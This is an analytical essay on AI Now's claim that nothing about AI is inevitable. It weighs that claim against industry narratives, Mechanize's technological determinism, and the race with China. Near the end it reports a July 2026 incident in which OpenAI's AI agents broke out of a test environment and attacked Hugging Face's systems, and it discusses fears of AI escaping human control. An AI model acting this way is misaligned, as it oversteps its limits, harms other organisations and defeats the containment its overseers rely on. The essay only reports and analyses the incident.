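# AI Now's claim that nothing about artificial intelligence is inevitable

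## What AI Now wrote and what it meant

The AI Now Institute is a US research institute that studies the social effects of artificial intelligence. It opened at New York University in November 2017, with a programme covering labour and automation, bias, civil rights, and the safety of critical infrastructure. In November 2021 Lina Khan, who then chaired the Federal Trade Commission (a US agency that enforces consumer-protection and competition law), took on three of the institute's staff as advisers on AI: its faculty director Meredith Whittaker, its director of global policy Amba Kak, and a research scholar, Sarah Myers West. They joined an informal AI Strategy Group alongside the agency's own technologists.

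OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, during the advisers' last month at the agency. On 11 April 2023, Kak and Myers West (2023) set out a policy agenda for the industry behind ChatGPT in *Confronting Tech Power*. The executive summary, which the AI Now Institute also published as a separate web page, contains the claim that "there is nothing about artificial intelligence that is inevitable."

Shortening the claim to "nothing about artificial intelligence is inevitable" preserves its literal meaning but omits its context. In the original, it is the second half of a sentence. In the first half, Kak and Myers West refer back to two cases, which they call "only a handful of examples", and say these make the claim clear. They are therefore drawing an inference from recent history, and a reader can ask whether the history supports it. They then write that the public can gain control over the trajectory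 of AI (what companies build, how fast, who owns it and where people use it) "only once we stop seeing AI as synonymous with progress".

### The argument

Both cases date from the years since the institute was founded. When its researchers wrote their 2018 report, the spread of facial recognition seemed well underway, but local campaigns then pushed city governments to ban it. Technology firms had a reputation for broadly beneficial innovation until workers, journalists and advocacy groups documented the harm their products did. Because both situations had looked settled and then changed, Kak and Myers West conclude that the future of AI is open too.

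AI Now was arguing against what can be called the inevitability narrative, meaning any account of AI that presents its development or spread as something no public decision could change. In *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?*, the ethicist Eisikovits (2024) lists the narrative's usual themes, that AI is already here, that it is indispensable, and that people who doubt it only hurt themselves. The narrative rests on technological determinism, the older and more general view that technology develops by its own logic and society adapts to it.

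People who equate AI with progress will see any limit on AI as a limit on progress, and will then discuss only how to adapt. That is the reason for the condition about "progress". Dropping this belief does not by itself give the public much control over AI, though, because others already control it. Kak and Myers West see the core problem as the concentration of power in Big Tech, the few very large US technology companies, at the time chiefly Google, Apple, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft. They trace that power to three advantages.

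- Data. Firms that watch the most people in the most detail have an edge in building consumer AI, and they buy what they cannot collect. Facebook acquired Onavo, a private-networking app, and used its traffic data to track competitors. What it learned there fed into its decision to buy WhatsApp for $19 billion.
- Computing power. Only a handful of companies run their own large-scale infrastructure. Start-ups rent from them, which makes the start-ups "barnacles on the hull of Big Tech". The estimates in the report put the cost of running ChatGPT at $3 million a month and the computing bill for training PaLM, a Google language model, at $20 million.
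- Geopolitical standing. Talk of a race between the United States and China recasts AI companies as national assets, which governments should boost and never restrain.

The computing figures now look dated. Two years later, the AI Now Institute put OpenAI's losses at $5 billion, which if anything strengthens the point about who can afford to take part.

### The four priorities and the burden of proof

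Kak and Myers West turn this diagnosis into four strategic priorities for campaigners. One is to work across policy areas. AI consists of data, models and computing power, so privacy or competition law can reach it. Italy's privacy regulator, for example, had just used data-protection law to ban ChatGPT. Another is to notice when industry has weakened a measure. Washington state's facial recognition law, passed with Microsoft's support, required audits, while many advocates wanted to stop the police from using the technology at all. A third is to use worker organising and shareholder pressure as well as legislation. One of the report's examples is an order of nuns, the Sisters of St. Joseph of Peace, who used shareholder proposals to seek a ban on Microsoft selling facial recognition to governments. Contestation here means public efforts to stop, slow or redirect AI through law, organising,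 strikes, votes or lawsuits.

The remaining priority, which Kak and Myers West put first, is to shift the burden of proof to companies. At present, after a company releases a system, somebody outside the company has to find the harm, prove it and work out a remedy. This is usually a journalist, an academic or an overstretched regulator, who has less money than the company and cannot see inside the system.

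The popular remedy is the algorithmic audit, a structured check of how a system behaves, often for bias. Kak and Myers West oppose making it the main policy response. Auditors have no agreed standard for which harms count or how to measure them. Some sell their services to the firms they examine. Independent auditors depend on data that the firms control, and their work still leaves people outside the company with the job of finding harm. Cathy O'Neil, who founded one of the first algorithmic auditing firms, said she would never take on Facebook because the harms were too diffuse for any audit template.

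Under the alternative, before releasing a product, a company would have to show that the product complies with the law and is fit for release, without the public having to show anything first. Kak and Myers West point to food and medicine, which governments already regulate in roughly this way, and to finance, where repeated crises persuaded people that banks should show they are controlling risks even when nobody can predict the exact form those risks will take. They want merger law to change in the same way, so that the buyer must show that a purchase will not damage competition.

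They also know that such a duty can fail. European data-protection law already requires firms to justify the data they collect, but Kak and Myers West describe that rule as "woefully underenforced", partly because nobody has settled what "necessary" means. It is unclear, for example, whether maximising advertising revenue counts as a reasonable purpose. They therefore pair the burden of proof with bright-line rules, which forbid a practice outright instead of weighing each case, and with moratoria, which are temporary legal halts. Their standard example of something to forbid is software that claims to read employees' emotions. An obvious worry is that no developer could prove a general-purpose model harmless. The proposal still bears on inevitability because, where release is the default, AI spreads whenever its opponents run out of money or attention, and that spread can look inevitable.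 If the company has to make its case first, inaction works against release.

### What "nothing" covers

AI Now's claim that nothing about AI is inevitable could mean that no capability, including human-level intelligence, is bound to arrive. It could instead mean that no particular use, owner or pace of development is fixed. Or it could be mainly a call to act, meant to keep people from giving up.

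Some people defend the claim about capabilities. *Human Level AI Is Not Inevitable*, a 2025 piece by the journalist Garrison Lovely in Obsolete, is one example. Kak and Myers West come closest to it in their chapter on large language models. They praise *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues, for asking "if, not how" society should build such models, and they complain that the label "foundational" makes wide adoption seem inevitable. But whether society should build something is a separate question from whether it can, or whether someone eventually will. Kak and Myers West don't argue in the report that research is about to stall. They show little interest in the question, and they complain that hype draws energy toward "far-off hypotheticals".

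Kak and Myers West's examples are nearly all about the terms on which AI is used. A city that bans facial recognition changes what its own police and offices may do with the software, but the software still exists and improves. A footnote to this example cites a December 2021 *Wired* article headlined "Face Recognition Is Being Banned—But It's Still Everywhere". The example about the reputation of technology firms involves no change in the technology. Elsewhere in the summary, they mention an Amsterdam appeal court's ruling against automated firing and opaque algorithmic pay, which also limits how the technology is used.

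The summary's opening paragraph also contains good evidence for the call to act. There Kak and Myers West write a nearly identical version of the famous sentence with a different verb, saying it is time for regulators and the public "to ensure" that they need accept nothing about AI as given. This wording suggests a call to act because people don't have to ensure what is already true. Kak and Myers West most likely meant both that the terms are open and that people should therefore do something about them. The two ideas fit together well, but the call to act is not evidence that the terms are open.

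The report's several counterexamples are enough to refute the view that everything about AI's course is fixed, but they don't establish that *nothing* is. That would require ruling out every possible exception, which a few successes can't do. Kak and Myers West also picked cases that their side won. Another part of the report gives some idea of the losses. It lists ten acquisitions from 2007 to 2022 in which a technology company tried to gain data by buying another company, and eight went through. Those losses don't prove inevitability either, since regulators could have blocked the mergers they allowed. The record supports the more modest claim that public decisions have sometimes changed outcomes that informed people took for granted.

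### An industry or a technology

The claim is easier to defend given what Kak and Myers West mean by "artificial intelligence". They write in the first footnote of the summary that the term "may be best understood as a marketing term rather than a fixed object". In the opening paragraph, a nearly identical version of the claim includes the parenthesis "(and the industry that powers it)". In this sense, AI is largely a set of companies and the products they sell under that name. Law and bargaining can clearly alter contracts, prices, mergers and product launches, so saying that none of them is inevitable is fairly modest. Readers who take AI to mean a scientific field, or a kind of machine, will think the claim is much bolder than the one Kak and Myers West argue for.

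AI Now is not quite consistent about this. Later in the summary, it urges policymakers to understand AI "materially", as a composite of data, models and large-scale computing, which sounds like a fixed object.

The inconsistency matters most for another of the report's slogans, "There is no AI without Big Tech." Kak and Myers West call dependence on a few firms' resources a "core attribute" of AI. If that is literally true, then at least the question of who controls AI looks settled. They also hold that growth and profit drive these companies "structurally and necessarily", which means the companies' motives are fixed too.

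The claim is defensible if the slogan is read as a description of 2023. In the chapter on language models, Kak and Myers West write that such models "currently" need resources on this scale. On this reading, the dependence would last only as long as companies build AI this way, and the public could still break up the industry, regulate it or decline the product. The summary allows for refusal in its last words, which say AI should serve the public "if we let it serve at all". Concentration even makes regulation easier, because a handful of firms forms what they call a choke point, and a government can regulate five companies more easily than five thousand. But Kak and Myers West are sceptical that open-source projects or start-ups can escape the large firms, so on their own account widely shared ownership of large-scale AI is a remote prospect. The public can mainly choose whether to have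 this kind of AI and under what rules, and has much less choice over who owns it.

### The 2025 restatement

The institute later made its claim narrower and more careful. *Artificial Power* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025), published on 3 June 2025, rejects the idea that "the current trajectory of AI" promoted by Big Tech is "inevitable", a word now placed in quotation marks. A full chapter disputes the industry narratives that make this trajectory look like the only one.

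In the executive summary, the AI Now Institute also concedes "a clear path dependency" in the industry's development. Path dependency means that earlier choices make some later choices easier and others harder, and the summary's history shows how this happened in AI. Around 2012, it became clear that existing algorithms improved a great deal with more data and computing power. The firms that already had both hired the people who knew how to use them. Their laboratories became a dominant presence at the main research conferences, which pulled the field further toward large scale, where the same firms had the advantage. Demand for data centres and electricity followed. No step in this sequence was unavoidable, but each made it harder to take a different course, a difficulty the 2023 sentence did not account for.

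The other change concerns whether AI works. In 2023 Kak and Myers West emphasized AI's failures, writing that across many domains the technology does not work as claimed. In 2025 Brennan and colleagues hold that the industry's course leads to a bad political and economic future "whether or not the technology even works well, on its own terms". They add that it often doesn't, a remark that looks weaker in late 2026, now that models are much more capable. Their main argument doesn't depend on that remark. They ask whether OpenAI's unaccountable power, tied to Microsoft's, is good for society, and improvements to ChatGPT don't settle that question.

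Brennan and colleagues now cite antitrust law as evidence that the course of AI can change. US courts had found that Google held illegal monopolies in search and advertising technology, and the Justice Department was asking for Google to be made to break up its advertising business and sell the Chrome browser. But they also find contrary evidence in the same proceedings. OpenAI offered to buy Chrome, which they take as a sign that AI start-ups cannot reach customers without Big Tech's infrastructure, and they repeat that there is no AI without Big Tech.

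Near the end, AI Now describes the sense that AI's supremacy is coming regardless as "only that: a feeling", and adds, "It is not reality—not yet, at least." The 2023 sentence did not include "not yet". By adding it, AI Now allows that enough investment and dependence could one day make the industry's account true. It also writes that the futures it would prefer "are not inevitable either".

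## The accounts of AI that the claim rejects

In "AI's False Gods", the first chapter of *Artificial Power*, Brennan and colleagues dispute the industry's narratives about competition with China, artificial general intelligence, the size of the investment in AI, and the harm that regulation supposedly does to innovation. All of these narratives draw on the belief that AI is the same thing as progress, which Kak and Myers West singled out in 2023.

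### AI as progress

Equating AI with progress lets people dismiss an objection without answering it. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) retells an early case of this described by the political theorist Langdon Winner. In the 1950s, researchers at the University of California developed a mechanical tomato harvester. It was expensive, so it suited large farms, and the tomato industry lost an estimated 32,000 jobs. An organisation representing farm workers sued university officials for spending tax money on a machine that benefited a few private interests. Many people dismissed the workers as opponents of technology, but the workers could object to who had paid for the machine and who gained from it without opposing machines in general.

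The most emphatic version today comes from Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. "We believe everything good is downstream of growth," he writes in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). Oldenburg and Papyshev point out in *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) that he treats worries about inequality or ethics as ideological or irrational, and often dismisses critics as "Luddites" or "communists".

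### AGI as the goal that outranks all others

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that can do most of the mental work people do, though definitions vary. The term dates from 1997, when it was used in contrast to expert systems, programs that followed explicit rules in one narrow field. Brennan and colleagues say that OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft defines AGI as AI that can create $100 billion in profits.

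Brennan and colleagues call AGI "the argument to end all other arguments". Companies say that AGI is close and that if one of them doesn't build it, another will, which gives governments an excuse to do nothing. The expected benefits are also so large that any present downside looks small beside them. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, has applied this reasoning to climate change. He argued that people aren't set up to coordinate on it, so the better bet is to build data centres and let AGI solve the problem. Unlike earlier promoters of technical fixes, promoters of AGI don't have to explain how the fix would work.

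To show that AGI is not close, Brennan and colleagues cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76 percent of nearly 500 researchers thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Models have advanced a great deal since then, so the survey is poor evidence about late 2026. Their other point is stronger because it doesn't depend on when AGI arrives. Even if it arrives next year, it doesn't follow that a government can stop funding science or that a town must accept a data centre. Somebody who expects AGI soon can fairly reply that a government should then give it priority over most other things, but that could mean restricting AGI as easily as subsidising it.

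### Investment too large to fail

In 2025 seven technology companies, including Microsoft and Nvidia, made up more than 30 percent of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. A collapse in AI would therefore hurt many people who never chose to invest in it, which gives politicians a reason to prevent one. Brennan and colleagues compare the resulting support to the bailouts of banks and carmakers, except that AI's value to the public is still unproven. The US Department of Energy identified sixteen federal sites for rapid data centre construction, and in April 2025 the Trump administration cited demand from data centres when it ordered an expansion of coal mining. Their evidence that AI companies are deliberately trying to become too big to fail comes mostly from the companies' spending and lobbying, since executives have little reason to announce such a strategy.

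AI Now also insists that building on this scale was a choice. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a model, R1, that in AI Now's view matched the leading American ones with far less computing power. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, still expected demand to grow: "As AI becomes more efficient and accessible, we will see exponentially more demand." He may be right, since people often buy much more of something when it gets cheaper. But if expensive and cheap models are both reasons to build more data centres, no finding about cost could be a reason not to build them.

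### Regulation as the enemy of innovation

In his manifesto, Andreessen calls the precautionary principle an "enemy" that "would have prevented virtually all progress since man first harnessed fire". The principle holds, roughly, that people should show a new thing is safe before they release it, which is close to what AI Now wants from AI companies. Other executives are milder. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (Pérez-Urbina, 2025) compares two articles by Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Pichai's 2020 article was headlined "Why Google thinks we need to regulate AI". By 2025 he wanted policy that addressed risks "without stymying innovation, progress and the positive impacts".

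Brennan and colleagues describe how the argument was used against California's SB 1047, which would have required the largest AI companies to document and review a narrow class of advanced models. Much of the industry fought the bill. Eight Democratic members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that they feared for "the innovation economy of California", and he vetoed it. As evidence that regulation and success can go together, Brennan and colleagues cite the chip designer Arm, which listed its shares and beat its quarterly estimates after Nvidia's attempt to buy it failed. But we can learn little about rules for AI models from the example of one chip designer.

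Leach notices that this account fits awkwardly with the others. Industry representatives describe AI as unstoppable, but also as fragile enough for a badly drafted law to stall it. Both can be true if AI is bound to arrive somewhere and the law determines only in which country. But then the claim of inevitability applies to the world as a whole, and the argument depends heavily on competition with China.

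### What senators heard

Leach mainly studies how these accounts reached lawmakers. In 2023 and 2024, a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee held six hearings titled "Oversight of AI", with 21 witnesses and about 15 hours of testimony. Leach sorted the witnesses by the interests they represented and grouped passages from the hearings by theme. Three ideas kept coming up: that AI would bring tremendous benefits, that it was inevitable, and that American companies were building it in line with American values. Leach concludes that industry witnesses promoted these ideas and senators took them up.

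The evidence on benefits fits that conclusion fairly well. At the first hearing, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company hoped its tools would one day help with "climate change and curing cancer", but added that current systems could not do this. At the second hearing, the subcommittee's chair, Senator Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses", without Altman's qualification. But the optimism didn't come only from companies. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who had signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, put the value of AGI at $14 quadrillion or more.

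It is less clear who influenced whom on inevitability. William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, told the third hearing that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle". Senator Cory Booker had used the same image two hearings earlier, so he can't have picked it up from Dally.

Blumenthal's reasoning is Leach's most important example. Blumenthal mentioned the experts who wanted a pause and said, "I don't think it's going to happen", because AI was in a gold rush with no rules and very few law enforcers. Two of those experts, Russell and Yoshua Bengio, testified at the same hearing. Leach concludes that Blumenthal followed the logic of inevitability and so ruled out any law that would slow or meaningfully shape AI, even though he thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away.

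The quotation doesn't support all of that. Blumenthal probably wanted law enforcers for the gold rush, since he complained that it had none and was chairing a series that included hearings called "Principles for Regulation" and "Legislating on Artificial Intelligence". Leach does show that Blumenthal dismissed a pause as unlikely without asking whether Congress should order one. He was forecasting a decision that was partly his to make, which is the habit AI Now objects to.

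Leach's paper puts industry representatives at ten of sixteen participants, which doesn't match the total of 21, and it lists Bengio as partly industry although he had called for a pause. Leach gives examples of each theme but doesn't count them, so a reader can't tell how much of the 15 hours the themes took up.

### What the study of texts can show

Pérez-Urbina started from 19 executives and investors with power over how AI develops, took two texts each from the seven who had written most on the subject between 2017 and 2025, and coded the 14 texts sentence by sentence. Ten combined the promise of a near-utopian future with the idea that technology drives progress. One of these is Altman's 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age*, which includes the line "everyone's lives can be better than anyone's life is now". In 13 of the 14 texts, the author acknowledged a risk and then justified it, played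 it down or proposed a technical remedy. The exception, Andreessen's manifesto, acknowledges no risks.

The figure of ten probably overstates how often executives call AI inevitable. Pérez-Urbina's category includes anyone who presents technology as the "essential, primary, or inevitable" engine of progress, and a person can think technology is essential without thinking it is inevitable. Altman wrote about what "can" happen. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft on balance opposed the doctrine in their texts, although five of the seven authors moved toward it over time.

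The narrative also exists outside these companies. Oldenburg and Papyshev cite an earlier comparison of policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany, all of which presented AI as inevitable and disruptive. *Resisting, Refusing, Reclaiming, Reimagining*, a 2025 paper on challenges to AI inevitability, cites articles from the *Guardian*, *Fast Company* and the *Law Gazette* with "inevitable" in their headlines. The paper argues that people use the word to press others to adopt AI or to prepare for developments that are still speculative. It sorts the opposition into the four activities in its title so that people who refuse a system and people who design a different one can see themselves as part of a common effort. This classification shows that people are trying to change AI's course, but not how often they succeed.

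It is harder to establish whether the narrative changes policy. Pérez-Urbina makes no claim about effects on society, and Oldenburg and Papyshev say it is unclear whether such ideas reach policymakers through lobbying, the media or some other channel. They suggest interviewing the people involved. SB 1047 is better evidence than any speech because a veto followed the argument about innovation, but companies were also lobbying hard, and it is hard to separate the effect of the argument from that of the lobbying.

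Studying texts also can't settle whether a claim is true. Dally's company, Nvidia, loses sales when governments restrict AI chips, which is a good reason to check what he said but not to reject it. He said that AI algorithms are widely published and that software can go anywhere "at the press of a button". That is correct, and no law can recall a published algorithm. But the same isn't true of Nvidia's chips, whose export the US government already restricts, and the largest future models will need such hardware as well as software.

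### The dispute with people who fear catastrophe

AI Now also criticizes the field of AI safety, which mostly shares its opposition to claims of inevitability. Many people in that field fear that advanced AI could escape human control and kill everyone. AI Now complained about "far-off hypotheticals" in the 2023 report, and Brennan and colleagues went further in 2025. They wrote that those most vocal about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or something comparably final, have done as much as anyone to speed the industry along. They argue that such warnings make flawed products sound all-powerful and encourage the idea that the United States must keep those products from China. They add that government safety institutes worked out many of their standards with companies such as Anthropic.

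By AI Now's own account, SB 1047 grew out of safety concerns, and large parts of the industry fought it "with all their might". If talk of catastrophe served the companies so well, they had little reason to fight the bill that came out of it.

AI Now's position had not softened by late 2026. On its *Press* page, the institute says its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, separated real safety concerns from "unsubstantiated extinction claims" in a November *WIRED* article. Khlaaf pointed to risk assessment, an established field with rigorous standards and methods. In October, Kate Brennan had pushed a *New York Times* discussion away from "abstract risk" and toward harms that AI companies cause now. AlgorithmWatch similarly worries that treating superintelligence as inevitable makes democratic governance and corporate accountability lower priorities.

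Safety advocates can reply that they don't treat AI's course as inevitable. The Future of Life Institute wants "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and strong public support for it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organisations in the field, wants governments to have an "off switch". Oldenburg and Papyshev nevertheless call its position fatalistic, because it treats disaster as nearly certain unless the world adopts its remedy. They make a similar criticism of Andreessen and of the Distributed AI Research Institute, whose founder, Timnit Gebru, contributed to AI Now's 2025 report. But it is not fatalistic to predict a disaster that people can still prevent. Each of these groups may be wrong about what will happen if nobody acts, but the two institutes clearly think that people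 can act.

Even some executives now say the pace is a choice. In September 2026, Amodei wrote that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve AI's capabilities, and Altman and Elon Musk endorsed the call (Millar, 2026, *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge*). Lennard (2026) was unimpressed, arguing in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that a debate about apocalypse or redemption distracts the public from data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich.

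But the term "far-off" has become hard to defend. In one event on Millar's list, which OpenAI admitted in July 2026, its AI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Discussing AI's rogue behaviour in the *New York Times*, AI Now's Boyan Milanov stressed that companies are responsible when they fail to follow standard cybersecurity protocols. A safety advocate would more likely see an early loss of control. Both views can be true, but they suggest different remedies. Ordinary security rules should be enough if carelessness is the whole problem, but if more capable models also get better at escaping, those rules may only delay the problem, and the case for a halt becomes much stronger.

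In November 2026 Zohran Mamdani's former campaign manager proposed that safety advocates unite with the populist left by adopting its analysis of corporate power. Mamdani, the mayor of New York City, had spoken the month before at the People's AI Assembly, which AI Now co-hosted. *Zohran Mamdani Backs Major Expansion of New York's Data Center Moratorium* (Yildirim, 2026) reported that he promised there to press the state's governor to sign a broader moratorium on data centres. People who fear superintelligence could support that too, since larger models need more data centres. Some safety advocates already want a broader movement. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* argues for making a pause politically plausible even if governments finally choose something else, and the Future of Life Institute now warns of AI "concentrating power in unaccountable institutions".

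The alliance would mean giving up some safety gains. In *The Flood*, Leicht describes a draft federal law that offered real safety gains in exchange for overriding many state AI laws. Prominent safety groups rejected it as industry capture, and one, Americans for Responsible Innovation, launched an advertising campaign that left out the law's safety merits. Refusing that trade may make sense for someone mainly concerned about corporate power, but someone who expects catastrophe within a few years has to consider whether a better offer will come in time.

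## The case that AI's course is largely fixed

Executives tend to call AI inevitable in passing, but Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) give an argument for it in *The future of AI is already written*. They founded Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate all work. They argue that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone now chooses. They compare civilisation to a stream flowing into a valley, where the water reaches the valley floor even if people put up barriers.

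### The argument from history and competition

Every invention depends on earlier ones, as the telescope depended on ground lenses. Barnett and colleagues argue that once the preconditions exist, somebody soon makes the invention, and often several people do so independently. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France found the same way of smelting aluminium. In 1876 lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly the same telephone on the same day. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022, only about two years after there was enough computing power to do so, judging by Nvidia's revenue. Societies that had never met also reached similar solutions. When the Spanish arrived in Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs already had irrigated farming, currency, a tax bureaucracy and a professional army.

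Useful inventions then spread because people who adopt them outcompete people who don't. Barnett and colleagues admit that some technologies look like exceptions. Americans nearly gave up on nuclear power, but they had coal and gas instead. Nobody clones humans, but cloning would take decades or centuries to give anyone an advantage. Their final rule, which is therefore narrower than the comparison with a stream, is that attempts to prevent a technology's development fail when it offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages. They cite nuclear weapons, Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery, and American restrictions on encryption in the 1990s, which collapsed within five years.

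They think AI meets this condition because a machine could in principle do any task. Software or equipment that helps a worker still needs the worker. A person has to be in the room to use a vacuum cleaner, while a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms at once. They therefore expect companies to choose full automation in the long run, and countries that refuse it to fall behind.

Mechanize would profit from this. In *Mechanize, Inc* (2025), the company's launch announcement, the same three founders say they will sell simulated workplaces and training data for automating jobs. They put the world's annual wages at about $60 trillion and call the market potential "absurdly large". Their essay on inevitability ends by inviting software engineers to apply.

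### What the examples leave open

Drago, who co-founded a company that builds AI to work for individual people, gives the most detailed reply in *Technocalvinism*. He points out that the Aztecs are an awkward example for Mechanize, because they put wheels on children's toys but didn't use them for transport. A lack of draught animals doesn't fully explain this, since people can push carts, and the Incas had llamas but used them only to carry loads. MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* gives an example from modern industry. Household refrigerators could have burned natural gas, and the article attributes their use of electricity to the electric power industry's influence over consumers.

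A list of inventions also contains only things that somebody invented. Drago observes that if the Romans had never made their unusually durable concrete, nobody would know it was missing. So the many simultaneous discoveries show that inventors often converge on the same inventions, but not that they discover every useful one.

Mechanize has a decent answer to the example of the Aztecs and the wheel. Drago himself says that many societies never developed states because they lacked the kind of competition that produces them. Aztec porters, similarly, didn't have to compete with carts. AI companies compete constantly, so we can learn little from the Aztecs about what those companies will do with a system that does an accountant's job for less money.

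Drago also objects that the theory can't be refuted, because Mechanize can say of any abandoned technology that its advantages weren't decisive. The objection is partly fair. The theory could be tested if someone judged a technology's advantages in advance, but Barnett and colleagues judge them afterwards. Even their main example, nuclear weapons, fits the theory only partly. Many countries that could build nuclear weapons, such as Germany and Japan, have not, and no country has used one in war since 1945.

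Drago's best example is renewable energy, which used to cost more than fossil fuels until support from governments and investors made it competitive. This is called differential technological development, which means speeding up a safer technology relative to a more dangerous one. It works with competition instead of against it, so someone who accepts most of Mechanize's premises could still try it. Drago wants to do the same for AI that assists people. He expects such products to improve faster because they have more potential customers, though he admits he can't guarantee success. He also relied on AI agents being weak in 2025, and they have improved a great deal since.

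But even if Mechanize is right that someone will build AI that can do every job, it still matters when. Barnett and colleagues concede that "delaying or regulating its use may be possible", and the pace and uses of AI are a large part of what AI Now says the public can change. Drago quotes Barnett's earlier estimate of a roughly one in three chance that wages would fall below subsistence level within 20 years. If that is at all likely, a ten-year delay would give governments time to arrange other incomes. Barnett and colleagues argue that delay is undesirable because they expect full automation to bring medical cures and great wealth, but this doesn't show that delay is impossible.

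Who builds a technology also matters. The telephone would have existed without Alexander Graham Bell, since Elisha Gray was developing one at the same time, but Bell got the patent. AI Now's main complaint is about ownership, and simultaneous discovery is not evidence about how many companies should own AI.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) borrows the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that technology opens a door and people decide whether to go through it. Jedlička doesn't dismiss determinism entirely, since it draws attention to physical limits that no policy can remove. But he rejects both the strict form and a weaker one that allows for feedback from society but still treats technical momentum as the main driver. The metaphor is less reassuring when a rival can adopt the technology first.

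Barnett and colleagues at Mechanize think the outcome is fixed but the date isn't, and they want an early date. Their recruiting may therefore be consistent with their belief, although Drago thinks people who believed an outcome was inevitable wouldn't need to work for it. Still, if engineers can bring the date forward by joining, they can also delay it by staying away.

*Human agency at stake* summarises another reply to Mechanize, which holds that a few people and moments have most of the influence on history, so technological paths diverge. The standard example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm. Drago's example from AI is OpenAI's decision to release ChatGPT, which set off the investment boom even though most people at the company didn't expect the product to succeed. This is good evidence that a small group can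 change the timing of AI development, but weaker evidence that it can change what AI eventually becomes, since another company might well have released something similar a year or two later.

### Whether anyone could know

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) ask what a person must assume to be confident that AI will transform society. The assumptions include that something non-biological can be intelligent and that we could tell, that very long stretches of history are a good guide to the future, and that technology will keep improving exponentially. To call the transformation inevitable, a person must be certain of all of them.

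Such forecasts have a poor record, whether they predict continued growth or a plateau. In the early twentieth century the historian Henry Adams predicted from the growth of coal extraction that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Theodore Modis, who thinks that growth usually levels off, fitted a curve to internet adoption in 2005 and expected it to stop at around 72 percent. In the United States it has since passed 90 percent. Fisher and Severini also cite a finding that research productivity halves about every 13 years, which would suggest a slowdown. But AI has advanced very quickly since they wrote and now does some of the research, so an early plateau looks less likely than it did.

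Their argument is a good one against Mechanize's confidence, but it doesn't show that people can steer AI's course. Something can be unpredictable and still be beyond human control, as the weather a month ahead is.

In 1993 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge argued that the gains from superintelligent machines would be so great that people would stop at nothing to build them first. Fisher and Severini think that if AGI becomes inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors came to believe that it was. Jedlička makes a similar point with the example of a bank run, in which a sound bank fails because its customers expect it to. Belief can speed up the building of a machine only if the machine is possible. Seeing through the belief doesn't help much if you are the only one who does, just as a customer who knows that the bank is sound should still withdraw her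 money if everyone else is queueing.

### If one country holds back

Governments are in much the same position as that customer. If the United States restrains its AI companies and China doesn't, the United States may lose its lead and the world will get the technology anyway. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how this reasoning became American strategy after the release of ChatGPT. Many people in policy circles came to think that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever got there first would have a lasting advantage. If they were right, finishing six months behind would be a disaster, and almost no rule would be worth a six-month delay. The government tried to slow China by restricting its access to chips. Washington still wanted to win the race after the administration changed. At an event in April 2026, four Republican senators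 discussed how to win it and broadly agreed that Washington should preempt the states and set a national policy that encourages development (The Washington Times, 2026).

AI Now's reply is mostly about who gains from the argument that there is an AI race. *AI's False Gods* lists measures that opponents fought by invoking the race, including a federal data protection law and a package of antitrust reforms in 2022. More recently, companies have also invoked it to seek policies they want, as when OpenAI argued that letting AI developers rely on fair use, an exception in copyright law, is a security imperative. AI Now's *Reject the Expansion of the Nuclear Industry* also objects that the "pretense" of an arms race is helping to discard nuclear safety thresholds in a revival of nuclear power that mainly serves AI.

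The AI race with China could be real even though companies clearly find it useful. It also doesn't serve every large company. The AI Now Institute itself says that export controls have closed off a huge market for American AI hardware and left Nvidia and Oracle deeply unhappy. AI Now is more convincing about particular laws. A privacy law or a merger review might slow development of the best American models slightly or not at all, and anyone who opposes one because of China should say how many months of delay it would cause.

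China's goal in the AI race is also unclear. An essay in American Affairs suggests that the Chinese state sincerely believes it will benefit more from spreading open-source AI and its applications than from having the most advanced model. If so, American limits on the largest models would hurt the United States less than Washington fears. But this helps AI Now's argument less than it seems to, because many of its proposals restrict where people use AI, which is where China would be competing.

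### An illustration with five developers

Voluntary restraint is fragile because it fails if even one developer goes ahead. Suppose, for illustration, that five developers could each build a dangerous system, and that each independently holds back with probability 0.8. The chance that all five hold back is 0.8^5, or about 33 percent, so there is roughly a two-in-three chance that at least one goes ahead. With ten developers, the chance that all hold back falls to about 11 percent. For a 90 percent chance that all five hold back, each would have to do so with a probability of about 98 percent.

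A common rule makes each developer more likely to hold back if a government can enforce it. Inspections and penalties deter developers from going ahead, and the rule removes one of their main reasons for doing so, the fear that a competitor will. If the rule raises each developer's probability of holding back to 0.99, all five hold back with probability 0.99^5, or about 95 percent.

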